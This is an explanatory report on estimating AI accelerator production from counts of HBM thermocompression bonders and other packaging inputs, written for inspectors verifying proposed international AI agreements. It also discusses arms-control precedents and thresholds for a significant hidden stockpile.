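# Estimating AI accelerator output from counts of packaging tools

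## How bonders, interposers and substrates lead to a finished accelerator

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's B300 or Huawei's Ascend 910C, is a package of chips for training and running AI models. It holds one or more logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of memory beside them. Factories assemble these packages with specialized machines, including thermocompression bonders ("bonders"), which join pieces of silicon with heat and pressure. Suppose an inspector counts 100 bonders in a country's memory factories. How many accelerators can those machines help produce in a year?

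Under one set of round-number assumptions, the estimate is about 2.77 million accelerators. No treaty in force provides for such a count, but several proposed AI agreements would put inspectors into chip factories, and those inspectors would need a way to estimate the number of accelerators from the equipment they saw.

### What the package contains

The bottom layer is the substrate, a small board that carries power and signals between the package and the server's circuit board. Manufacturers build it up from layers of insulating film made by the Japanese company Ajinomoto, which is why it is called an ABF (Ajinomoto build-up film) substrate.

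The substrate's wiring is too coarse to connect logic to memory. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count more than a thousand wires between a processor and a single stack of current memory, a density that neither a circuit board nor a substrate can reach. A second layer on top of the substrate, the interposer, therefore holds the fine wiring. The oldest form of interposer is a thin slab of silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, puts the limit for that form at about 2,700 square millimeters in *CoWoS®*, a description of its packaging process. For larger packages, TSMC recommends interposers of polymer and copper, or molded ones with small silicon bridges set into them, and an inspector who looked only for large silicon slabs would miss both types.

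The interposer holds the logic dies (a die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) and the high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Each HBM stack has a base die with 8 or 12 memory dies, called DRAM dies, on top. The stack height is the number of DRAM dies, so a stack with 12 is "12-high". The research group Epoch AI describes Nvidia's Blackwell as joining two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

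### The order of manufacture

Memory comes first. Etching machines cut vertical holes through the DRAM wafer, and deposition and plating tools fill them with metal, so that power and signals can pass up the stack. A temporary bonder fixes the wafer to a carrier while a grinder thins it. Plating tools add tiny solder bumps, and a saw cuts the wafer into dies. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes test stacks made from silicon 50 micrometers thick, with bumps 20 micrometers wide. The researchers used an X-ray microscope to look for hidden voids and misaligned joints.

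The bonder then stacks the dies, making one bond for each DRAM die, so a 12-high stack takes 12 bonds. Samsung and Micron complete a full thermocompression step at every layer, while SK Hynix, the Korean firm that supplies much of Nvidia's HBM, melts the joints in a batch afterward. Patel and colleagues describe SK Hynix's method as far more productive, so one bonder there may produce more memory than one elsewhere.

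The finished stacks go to a packaging plant, where the dominant process is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), named for its sequence of steps. The plant first makes a wafer of interposers, forming their wiring and vertical connections with much the same kinds of tools that make chips. Bonders then attach the logic dies and HBM stacks to the interposers side by side. Counterpoint Research calls thermocompression the most used method for this step. The alternative is a placement tool followed by an oven, which can melt the solder in hundreds or thousands of packages at once, according to SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3*. According to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*, the plant then thins the wafer from below until the vertical connections show, adds larger bumps, cuts the wafer into separate interposers and bonds each one to a substrate. The last steps are encapsulation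 and testing.

Bonders are thus used both in the memory factory and for assembly on the interposer, and the inspector has to distinguish between the two. A package with two logic dies and eight 12-high stacks needs 96 bonds in the memory factory but only ten on the interposer. The 100 bonders in the example are all on memory lines.

### Why packaging is a plausible place to count

Most of an advanced logic factory's output is not for AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates that in 2025 four US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) consumed about 90% of the world's HBM by value and about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was similar, with shares of over 90% for both HBM and CoWoS and about 12% for logic. The true AI share of HBM is probably higher, since Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists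 Huawei, Microsoft and Meta among the designers not counted.

Epoch AI makes these estimates from outside the companies. It uses company revenues and inventories to infer how many chips of each type the designers made, then multiplies those counts by the memory, interposer area and logic area that each chip needs. The inspector would run this conversion in reverse, from component quantities to chip counts.

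If the shares are roughly right, a large HBM line is strong evidence of accelerator production, while a large logic fab is only weak evidence of it. Logic capacity is also easy to redirect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a softer constraint because AI firms could outbid phone and PC makers for existing wafers, whereas getting more HBM or packaging meant waiting for new capacity.

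Another advantage of bonders is that few companies make them. Hanmi, a Korean toolmaker, held a near monopoly in bonders for HBM when Patel and colleagues wrote, and had been SK Hynix's only supplier until the autumn of 2024. When Hanmi withdrew its service engineers in April 2025, in a dispute over an order to a competitor, SK Hynix risked being unable to ship its main products within weeks or months. Yole Group's *Advanced packaging is the engine driving back‑end equipment growth* estimates the market for thermocompression bonders at about $542 million in 2025, tiny by the standards of chip equipment. Inspectors could check their counts against sales and service records from a handful of firms.

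There is less reason to count bonders than to watch packaging in general. The industry quotes HBM capacity in terms of the tools that make the vertical connections, because those tools are the main bottleneck when a factory converts ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, doubt that restrictions on the newest bonders matter much to China's leading memory maker, CXMT, since it can run older machines more slowly at little extra cost. A count of bonders that omits make and model therefore leaves considerable uncertainty about output.

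### The formula

The whole conversion fits on one line:

**accelerators per year = bonders × bonds per hour × 8,760 × utilization × stack yield × packaging yield ÷ (stack height × stacks per accelerator)**

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bonders | The number of machines on memory-stacking lines. | 100 |
| Bonds per hour | The number of dies one bonder places in an hour of production; makers call it units per hour. | 600 |
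| 8,760 | The number of hours in a year. | 8,760 |
| Utilization | The share of all calendar hours in which a bonder is making product. | 60% |
| Stack yield | The share of started memory stacks that work; with 99% success per layer and 12 layers, it is 0.99 to the 12th power. | 88.6% |
| Packaging yield | The share of started accelerator packages that work. | 95% |
| Stack height | The number of DRAM dies, and so of bonds, in one stack. | 12 |
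| Stacks per accelerator | The number of HBM stacks in one package. | 8 |

In the example, the bonders make about 315 million bonds a year. At 12 bonds per stack, that is enough to start 26.3 million stacks, of which 23.3 million work. Each package uses eight stacks, so the working stacks are enough to start 2.91 million packages, and 95% of those, or 2.77 million, become working accelerators.

The estimate multiplies and divides its terms, so a 10% error in the bonder speed changes the result by 10%, and errors in several terms compound. The design of the accelerator matters just as much, so an inspector with an exact count of the machines still has to know what the factory is making. If the country built packages with four stacks instead of eight, the same 100 bonders would support 5.5 million packages.

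### The smallest ceiling

Bonders limit the number of memory stacks, but an accelerator also needs an interposer, a substrate and logic dies. Each input sets its own ceiling:

- **memory:** working stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator × packaging yield
- **interposers:** interposer wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- **substrates:** substrates × packaging yield
- **logic:** working logic dies ÷ logic dies per accelerator × packaging yield

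Packaging yield appears in all four ceilings because when a package fails, its memory, interposer, substrate and logic dies are usually lost too. Output cannot exceed the lowest ceiling. If the country in the example had enough interposer wafers for only two million finished accelerators, the estimate would be two million, and more bonders would not raise it.

The input that limits accelerator output can change within months. Epoch AI estimates that the four US designers took 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, so packaging was the limit. TSMC then expanded CoWoS capacity, the designers' share fell to around 85%, and HBM became the scarce input.

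Huawei's position in 2025 shows how widely the limits on accelerator output can differ. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast that China's logic factories could support more than five million Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026, but they expected CXMT to make only about two million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators. By these figures, an estimate based on logic wafers alone would have been more than fifteen times too high.

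### Capacity and output, flow and stock

The formula gives what the tools could make at an assumed utilization. Actual output may be lower because DRAM dies run short, a customer cancels or a new line is not yet running steadily. Even for TSMC's packaging lines, which analysts watch closely, outsiders have trouble telling how much output differs from capacity. The 15% or so of CoWoS capacity that the four designers did not use in late 2025 may have gone to other customers or stood idle, or it may be an error in the estimate. Epoch AI treats this remainder as only a rough indication.

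Sales figures have the opposite fault, since they leave out what a company has made but not sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, and US export restrictions in April of that year had stranded another 600,000 to 700,000 of its H20s. All of these had already been packaged, so an estimate from tool counts would have included them without adjustment. This is an advantage when the concern is accelerators that never reach a market.

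The formula also gives only annual output, whereas a country's computing power depends on its stock of accelerators, meaning those it has made or imported minus those it has exported or scrapped. Three years at the example's rate would add 8.3 million accelerators. For comparison, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

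Parts accumulate too, and this is harder for a tool count to handle. By the estimate of Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, China had acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks by September 2025. Samsung shipped seven million of them in the single month between the announcement of US controls and their enforcement. No bonder in China placed those dies. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 shows the effect:

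| Source of memory | Accelerators in 2026 (median estimate) |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM from Chinese makers | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| **Total** | **1,500,000** |

A perfect count of the bonders in China's HBM factories would have accounted for 240,000 of these accelerators, or 16%. Half of the total falls outside the formula because those accelerators carry no HBM. They are poorer products, with less memory bandwidth than the older 910C, and Huawei has aimed them at a part of the workload that needs less bandwidth. An inspector would still have to look for stored memory and designs that avoid HBM, as well as for machines.

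### Who wants chip production monitored

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025. Under Article VI, monitoring would start with the fabrication of HBM and logic chips and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the finished chips reach declared data centers. Production would stop at any factory that could not be monitored. The draft cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants. It leaves the methods of monitoring to an annex that has not yet been written.

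Other authors focus on the logic fabs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose registering the key production facilities, inspecting them continuously and tracking chips from there to the data center. They think this is relatively easy for new chips, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists controls on lithography machines and silicon wafers, as well as inspections to confirm that a fab makes no more chips than permitted.

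Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals. Six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs and two would cap output. Counting packaging tools is not among their categories, but they suggest that tracking manufacturing equipment as well as chips would strengthen controls if covert factories became practical. They consider such factories infeasible today because frontier chips require large, complex facilities.

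The draft treaty, one of the two proposals with a cap, would let its Executive Council limit each year's production to replacing aging chips and a modest expansion for approved uses, so that no country could stockpile chips that would shorten its path to superintelligence after leaving the agreement.

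## How large a hidden stockpile would have to be to matter

An inspector checking such a cap cannot rule out every hidden accelerator, so the parties have to decide how many would be too many. That number determines how precise the estimate must be, because hidden production shows up only as a gap between what the tools could make and what the country declares. In the example, one million accelerators are 36% of a year's output, and a fairly rough estimate might expose a gap of that size. Ten thousand are only 0.4%, and a 1% error in the speed of the bonders would hide nearly three times that many.

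Arms control negotiators faced the same question with missiles. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote, "Total certainty is unobtainable: what scale of evasion would be militarily significant?"

### The test from the missile treaties

Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, traces the American standard for which violations matter to the 1970s. A militarily significant violation was one that might undermine the security of the other parties, and officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were confident of detecting such a violation in time to offset it. The Reagan administration replaced this standard with "effective verification". In 1988 Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, Reagan's arms control adviser Paul Nitze said this meant that the United States should detect any militarily significant violation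 "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" (quoted in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*). Inspectors may therefore be able to miss a small violation, but they need to find a large one early enough for a response.

According to Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union could hide some missiles, but argued that a significant secret force would carry great cost and risk and would become less reliable each year without flight tests. Senator Jesse Helms replied that one intelligence estimate allowed for up to 300 missiles beyond the 650 the Soviets had declared. Nitze agreed that estimates varied and said the declaration fell broadly within their range. The Senate approved the treaty, although by that estimate the hidden stock could have been almost half as large as the declared one.

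Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, writes that the United States learned of undeclared Soviet-made SS-23 missiles in three Eastern European countries only in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. There were 72 of them, compared with the 1,846 missiles the Soviets eliminated under the treaty. The US government concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control for the Senate, finds the case confusing because the United States had a similar arrangement with West Germany. He judges the six other violations on the government's list militarily insignificant and attributes most of them to sloppiness.

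In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates assured the U.S. Senate that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating or breakout" under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Much of his reasoning was that American submarines at sea would survive however many warheads Russia added, and that the United States could quickly load more warheads of its own. The Senate's foreign relations committee accepted this but conceded that Russia's exact number of deployed warheads would remain hard to determine.

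Both arguments are weaker for accelerators. An owner can test and use them in secret, so they do not lose reliability as untested missiles do. A country that has given up large training runs has no equivalent of a missile submarine at sea. Resuming training would take time, and a rival with a hidden stockpile would already have started. An AI treaty would therefore probably need a lower threshold, relative to the forces involved, than the missile treaties did.

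### The objection that any violation matters

Officials in the Reagan administration thought the older standard was too lenient. Woolf explains that they expected the United States to suffer politically if the Soviets seemed able to break treaties at will, even if the violations did no military harm. She adds that the two standards looked much alike in practice, once officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate.

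The best-known case is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defense allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, but this one stood inland. It was unsuitable for directing a missile defense, and Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, call its military significance questionable. They still find it understandable that Washington pursued the matter, because the radar raised doubts about Soviet compliance elsewhere. The Soviets eventually admitted the violation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, however, lists it among the most serious examples of militarily significant violations. Since experts disagreed about the significance of a building visible in satellite photographs, the parties to an AI agreement would do well to settle beforehand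 on how large a hidden stockpile would have to be to matter.

The same objection came up again over New START. The Washington Times (2010) reported that a classified State Department study found Russia would gain little by cheating, given the size of American forces. A senior Republican senator questioned why the United States had spent time and money on a treaty it expected Moscow to violate.

James Baker, then Secretary of State, gave a partial answer in 1992. According to Hafemeister, Baker kept Nitze's definition but added that inspectors should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. This addition suits factories better than radars, since running a small undeclared production line repeats the violation every year.

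### Three ways to set a number for AI

There is no agreed number of accelerators that counts as significant, whereas nuclear inspectors have an agreed quantity for uranium. Candidate thresholds for accelerators range from 16 to about two million.

One candidate for the size at which a hidden stockpile matters is the limit written into a draft treaty. These limits are usually set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a computation, or in FLOP per second. Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical limits in four proposals: the draft treaty on superintelligence, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table converts limits on speed into numbers of Nvidia H100s, at 989 trillion operations per second each.

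| Proposal | Largest training run allowed | Monitoring or licensing above | Prohibition above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | no limit on speed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no limit on speed | no limit on speed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |

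*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the reasoning behind the lowest figure, 16 H100s. Running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, these chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring of training begins, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where training is banned. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the rule by accident. The rule also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes. Thirty-two of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would match 16 H100s in computing power, but nine, with 144 gigabytes each, would exceed the memory limit.

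A threshold of 16 accelerators is sensible for deciding which clusters must be declared, but it is too small for judging a production estimate, because no count of factory tools could reveal that 17 accelerators were missing. The prohibitions at 10,000 and 100,000 H100s are more useful here, since two of the proposals treat those sizes as too dangerous to permit.

A second candidate is the number of accelerators in a frontier training run, on the reasoning that a stockpile matters once it allows the activity that the treaty bans. Epoch AI puts that number at tens of thousands. Accelerators differ widely in computing power, so comparing stockpiles requires a common unit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, or an average of 3.9 "H100-equivalents" each. At that average, a run on 30,000 new Nvidia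 accelerators uses about 117,000 H100-equivalents. A country with only Ascend 950DTs, each worth about half an H100, would need about 234,000 of them to match it.

Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. The threshold therefore has to apply to a country's whole hidden stock, not only to its largest hidden data center.

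The last candidate threshold is a share of the rival's total stock, which follows the logic of the missile treaties most closely. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* describes the checks in the 1991 START treaty as a way to be fairly confident that cheating would be insignificant beside 6,000 permitted warheads. For AI, Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to China, leaving up to 19 million elsewhere. A threshold of one tenth would be hard to negotiate because China could hide 1.9 million accelerators before it mattered to the rest of the world, while the United States could hide only 112,000 before it mattered to China.

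The draft treaty rejects shares for a different reason, which is that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. This is persuasive for an agreement that bans large training runs. If the owners of 19 million declared accelerators may not use them for training, those chips do not offset a hidden stock of 100,000, which could be the only one in the world used to develop a more capable model. A share makes more sense for an agreement that only keeps two countries' computing power in balance.

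### What moves the threshold

Better algorithms lower the number of accelerators a hidden stockpile would need to matter. The draft treaty cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a task that takes 100,000 accelerators now would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Progress can also come in jumps. The same study estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold by itself. The draft treaty would restrict research partly for this reason. Without such a restriction, any threshold written as a fixed number of accelerators would soon be too high.

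How large a stockpile must be to matter also depends on its purpose. A country that already holds a dangerous model, whether it trained the model before the treaty or stole it, can use hidden accelerators without a large training run. The draft treaty acknowledges that its framework concentrates on training, and that controls would have to extend to running models once a model capable of catastrophic harm existed. Running many copies of a model does not require one large cluster, since each group of accelerators that can hold a copy works separately. Every additional group adds some capacity, so there is no sharp threshold.

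A chip's quality also depends on what it is used for. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950DT to deliver less in practice than its rating of half an H100, because Huawei's software is less mature. But the chip's memory bandwidth is comparable to an H100's, and bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text. A stock of 100,000 Ascend 950DTs might therefore count as 50,000 H100s for training and considerably more for running a finished model.

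### Accumulation

Even a small hidden production line can build a significant stockpile over several years. A country that made 30,000 undeclared accelerators a year would have 120,000 after four years, minus any that had failed. In the example, each bonder supports about 27,700 accelerators a year, so the country would need little more than one undeclared bonder, along with enough interposers, substrates and logic dies for the accelerators.

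Failures slow the growth. If a fraction *f* of the existing stock fails each year and the line adds *p* new accelerators, the stock after *n* years is:

**stock = p × (1 − (1 − f)^n) ÷ f**

With an assumed failure rate of 5%, the four-year stock is about 111,000 accelerators; with 10%, it is about 103,000. Retirement could matter more than failures. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, says AI chips typically have a lifecycle of only a few years. If every accelerator lasted exactly four years, the stock would level off at 120,000, but a country that could not easily replace its accelerators might keep old ones running longer.

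A hidden stockpile becomes useful sooner if algorithms improve while it grows. At 30,000 a year, a country needs more than three years to collect 100,000 accelerators. If the number required for the same task fell threefold each year, the country would have enough after little more than one year. That leaves little time for the response that Nitze's definition requires. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) sets a target for inspectors of a 95% probability of finding at least one site of a covert network within two years. In two years, the line in this example would have made 60,000 accelerators.

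### Three test sizes

The candidate sizes vary, but 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million accelerators cover most of the range. The table assumes all the accelerators are Ascend 950DTs running at half their peak speed. H100s would take half as long. Accelerators spread over several hidden sites would probably take longer.

| Hidden accelerators | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Share of a year's output in the example |
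|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.3 days | 6.4 years | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 5.6 hours | 7.7 months | 3.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 34 minutes | 23 days | 36% |

A hidden stockpile of 10,000 accelerators could exceed the strictest training limit, 10^24 FLOP, in under three days. In about a week it could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but it would be too small for a current frontier run. Training above 10^24 FLOP would seriously violate a treaty that set that limit, but the stockpile would barely alter the balance of computing power between the United States and China.

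**100,000 accelerators** are enough for a large training run, though they have less than half the computing power of the 30,000 new Nvidia accelerators in the run described above. They could exceed even the loosest of the four training limits within eight months. Their computing power is about 6% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

A hidden stockpile of one million accelerators would nearly double the number attributed to China. It could support several frontier training runs at once, or one run while most of the accelerators ran finished models. Even so, it would have only about 2% of the computing power that Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026. A country would need nine undeclared bonders like those in the example to make that many accelerators in four years.

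## From bonders to memory stacks: throughput and stack height

Nine undeclared bonders, each making 600 bonds an hour, could supply the memory for a million hidden accelerators in four years. At 300 bonds an hour a country would need about 18 machines, and at 1,000 it would need only five or six. An inspector can count the machines by walking through a factory, but their speed is harder to establish because the same model runs faster or slower depending on the process.

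### One bonding cycle

A bonder builds HBM on a wafer of base dies, adding one DRAM die at a time. An arm lifts a die from the sawn DRAM wafer, turns it over and passes it to the bond head, which carries it into place. Cameras check the die's position against the layer below. The head then presses the die down, heats it until the solder bumps melt, cools it until the solder sets, releases it and returns for the next one.

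Most of that time goes into changing the temperature. The toolmaker Kulicke & Soffa broke down one cycle of film-based bonding in *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016):

| Step | Share of the cycle |
|---|---|
| Heating | 40% |
| Cooling | 31% |
| Moving to the transfer point | 7% |
| Moving to the alignment point | 7% |
| Aligning | 5% |
| Handling the substrate | 4% |
| Transferring the die to the head | 3% |
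| Moving to the bonding point | 3% |

On these figures, halving the time for heating and cooling would raise output by 55%, compared with only 17% from halving the time for all the mechanical steps. Cooling takes longer per degree than heating. Kulicke & Soffa's head could heat at 350 °C per second but cool at only about 130 °C per second. *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, a specification sheet from the Dutch toolmaker Besi, lists rates of 200 °C per second for heating and 100 °C per second for cooling.

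The temperature at which the head can pick up the next die therefore has a large effect on speed. In film-based bonding, each die carries a film that turns tacky when warm, so the head normally had to cool to 80 °C before touching it. Kulicke & Soffa developed a way to handle the film at 150 °C, which raised output on a two-head machine from 1,236 to 1,726 dies an hour, or from one die every 5.8 seconds per head to one every 4.2 seconds. An inspector could not tell from the machines' appearance that one was 40% faster.

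Processes without film have a similar bottleneck. They use flux, a liquid that removes oxide so that the solder can wet the metal. If the head dips each die in flux, the head has to cool to around 80 °C first, and the dip adds more than half a second. Kulicke & Soffa demonstrated this process at 6.9 seconds per die. Instead printing the flux onto the surface below cut the cycle to 4.8 seconds.

### Film-based bonding and mass reflow

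Memory makers use two main methods of stacking. Samsung and Micron use thermocompression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF), in which the bonder completes each joint before placing the next die. The film softens under heat and pressure, flows into the gap between the dies and hardens there while the solder forms the electrical connections. The bond head goes through the whole temperature cycle for every layer.

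SK Hynix also used film up to the second generation of HBM. In 2019 it switched to mass reflow with molded underfill (MR-MUF), which moves most of the heating out of the bonder. In *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*, Lee, Park and colleagues describe how the company's engineers built 8-high stacks this way. A machine dips each memory die in flux and places it on the stack without bonding pressure. When all the stacks on the wafer are complete, an oven melts every solder joint at once. A molding press then fills the gaps and covers the wafer with liquid epoxy.

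The main risk in this method is that a thin die bends in the oven and some of its bumps fail to join. The engineers found that they could tolerate 30 micrometers of bending instead of 20 by changing the order in which they placed the dies. Neighboring dies on a DRAM wafer tend to bend the same way, and the new order spread them across different stacks.

For 12-high stacks, SK Hynix had to use dies 40% thinner than before, and bending became a serious problem. Its solution, introduced in 2023, was to heat each die briefly as it lands on the stack. SK Hynix says the heat fuses the die's bumps to thin pads on the die below, holding the die flat until the oven completes the joints. This temporary attachment, called tacking, probably explains why a company that melts its solder in batches still buys thermocompression bonders.

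Most of the evidence indicates that mass reflow is faster. Eitan's 2026 white paper for the toolmaker ASMPT, *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, lists lower throughput and higher cost as the disadvantages of film. In a 2024 statement reprinted by TechPowerUp, SK Hynix said that mass reflow had raised productivity fourfold. That figure comes from the company selling the memory. It also covers the whole process, so it does not mean that each bonder places four times as many dies.

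ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), live notes from a company talk, contradicts this. It credits film with high productivity and low thermal resistance, and mass reflow with better control of bending. Eitan reports the opposite on all three, and Lee and colleagues measured memory running 14 °C cooler with mass reflow than with film. The note-taker probably swapped two columns of a slide.

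### What tacking gains

When a factory tacks dies first and finishes the joints together, the time per die is:

**time per die = tacking time + batch time ÷ dies in the batch**

Sahoo, Ren and Iyer (2023), in *A High Throughput Two-Stage Die-to-Wafer Thermal Compression Bonding Scheme*, tested this at the University of California, Los Angeles. They were joining copper directly to copper, which is slow because metal grains have to grow across the joint. Their earlier one-step process took at least 30 seconds per die, or at most 120 dies an hour. In the new process, the bonder spent ten seconds tacking each die to the wafer: three for cleaning, two for aligning and five for pressing it into place. The wafer then went into a furnace for an hour. That hour was shared among 2,500 dies and added only 1.4 seconds to each, so output rose above 300 dies an hour. The researchers thought faster tacking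 could raise output to 1,100 dies an hour.

Their dies were two millimeters square and had no solder, so we can't infer much about HBM from their speeds, but the same arithmetic applies. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for roughly 600 base dies of the size that Lee and colleagues used. With 12 memory dies on each, a batch of one wafer contains 7,200 memory dies, so even an hour in the oven would add only half a second per die. The bonder can also start on the next wafer while the oven runs. SemiAnalysis notes that ovens are cheap and that one oven can keep up with many placement tools.

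For soldered memory, the best available estimate is that tacking doubles a machine's speed. *IFTLE 370 3D-ASIP Part 3*, by Garrou, reports a talk in which Tom Strothmann of Kulicke & Soffa projected that tacking could raise a machine's output from 1,700 to 3,500 dies an hour on film-based stacks of four. His projection assumed that separate equipment would finish the bonds.

An inspector therefore needs to know which method a factory uses before assigning a speed to its bonders. The inspector should be able to tell from the other equipment, since film has to be laminated onto wafers, while mass reflow needs ovens and molding presses. A count of thermocompression bonders could also miss some stacks. Lee and colleagues made 8-high stacks without bonding pressure, although SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that thermocompression had become mandatory for stacks of eight or more. A country content with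 8-high stacks might place its dies with ordinary flip-chip machines, which SemiAnalysis rated at 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour.

### Published speeds

All the dated speeds in this table are from before 2025 and should be read as history. Besi's specification sheet carries no date.

| Date | Equipment and process | Dies per hour | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two heads, film, collecting dies at 80 °C | 1,236 | Maker's process speed | *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* |
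| 2016 | Two heads, film, collecting dies at 150 °C | 1,726 | Maker's process speed | *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* |
| 2016 | Dies dipped in flux | About 1,000 | Maker's demonstration | *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* |
| 2016 | Flux printed on the surface below | Over 1,500 | Maker's demonstration | *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* |
| 2016 | Two heads, "sprint" speed | 3,500 | Maker's specification | *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* |
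| 2018 | Film, stacks of four, tacking only | 3,500 | Maker's projection | Garrou |
| 2022 | Advanced thermocompression bonders in general | 500 to 1,000 | Analysts' estimate | SemiAnalysis |
| 2023 | Copper to copper, tacking and then a furnace | Over 300 | Laboratory result | Sahoo and colleagues |
| Undated | Besi Datacon 8800, two heads | Up to 1,000 | Maker's rating | Besi |

Speeds for the bonders that memory makers buy today are hard to find. Evertiq's *Hanmi Semiconductor launches TC Bonder 4 for HBM4* (2025) announced Hanmi's current model, the TC Bonder 4, for a generation of memory with up to 16 layers. According to Chiang's *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (2026), Hanmi was still exhibiting it for that purpose in October 2026. Eitan calls ASMPT's Firebird a high-throughput machine but gives no number. Hanwha sells the SFM5 Expert, and Samsung buys from its affiliate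 Semes as well as from Toray and Shinkawa, as Asia Business Daily's *Behind the HBM Competition, Their Own War* reported in 2024. A single company's lines may therefore contain bonders from three makers, each with its own speed.

None of the figures in the table records a memory factory's output. The closest is SemiAnalysis' range of 500 to 1,000, which is an outside estimate and, as SemiAnalysis notes, varies widely with the accuracy the customer demands. Makers' ratings can be far higher than the speed of a real process. Kulicke & Soffa's sprint speed of 3,500 dies an hour was 2.8 times what its two-headed machine achieved with film collected at 80 °C. An inspector who used brochure speeds could therefore nearly triple the output estimate, even with a correct count of machines.

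The bonder's own logs are a better source for cycle time. Kulicke & Soffa compared the logs from a customer's machine with a model's prediction of the process speed to find out which steps were running slow. Inspectors with access to such logs could measure the cycle time directly. Without access, they could time a bonder with a stopwatch, though the operator might slow it down for the visit.

The example's 600 bonds per hour is at the lower end of SemiAnalysis' range. This is cautious for a two-headed bonder using film, but it could be much too low for a newer machine with more heads or for one that only tacks.

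### Counting heads, and the right machines

A bonder can have several heads working in parallel, and published speeds usually refer to the whole machine. In Kulicke & Soffa's demonstration with dipped flux, one head took 6.9 seconds per die, or 522 dies an hour, so the quoted speed of about 1,000 dies an hour must be for two heads. An inspector who applied that speed to each head would estimate twice the machine's actual output.

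The opposite error is to treat all machines as equal. DKSH's *HANMI*, a distributor's catalog, includes models with four bonding heads and advertises "quadruple" productivity for them. If each head matched the pace of Kulicke & Soffa's older film process, one die every 5.8 seconds, the machine would make about 2,470 bonds an hour, roughly four times the example's speed. At that rate, 100 machines would support 11.4 million accelerators a year instead of 2.77 million.

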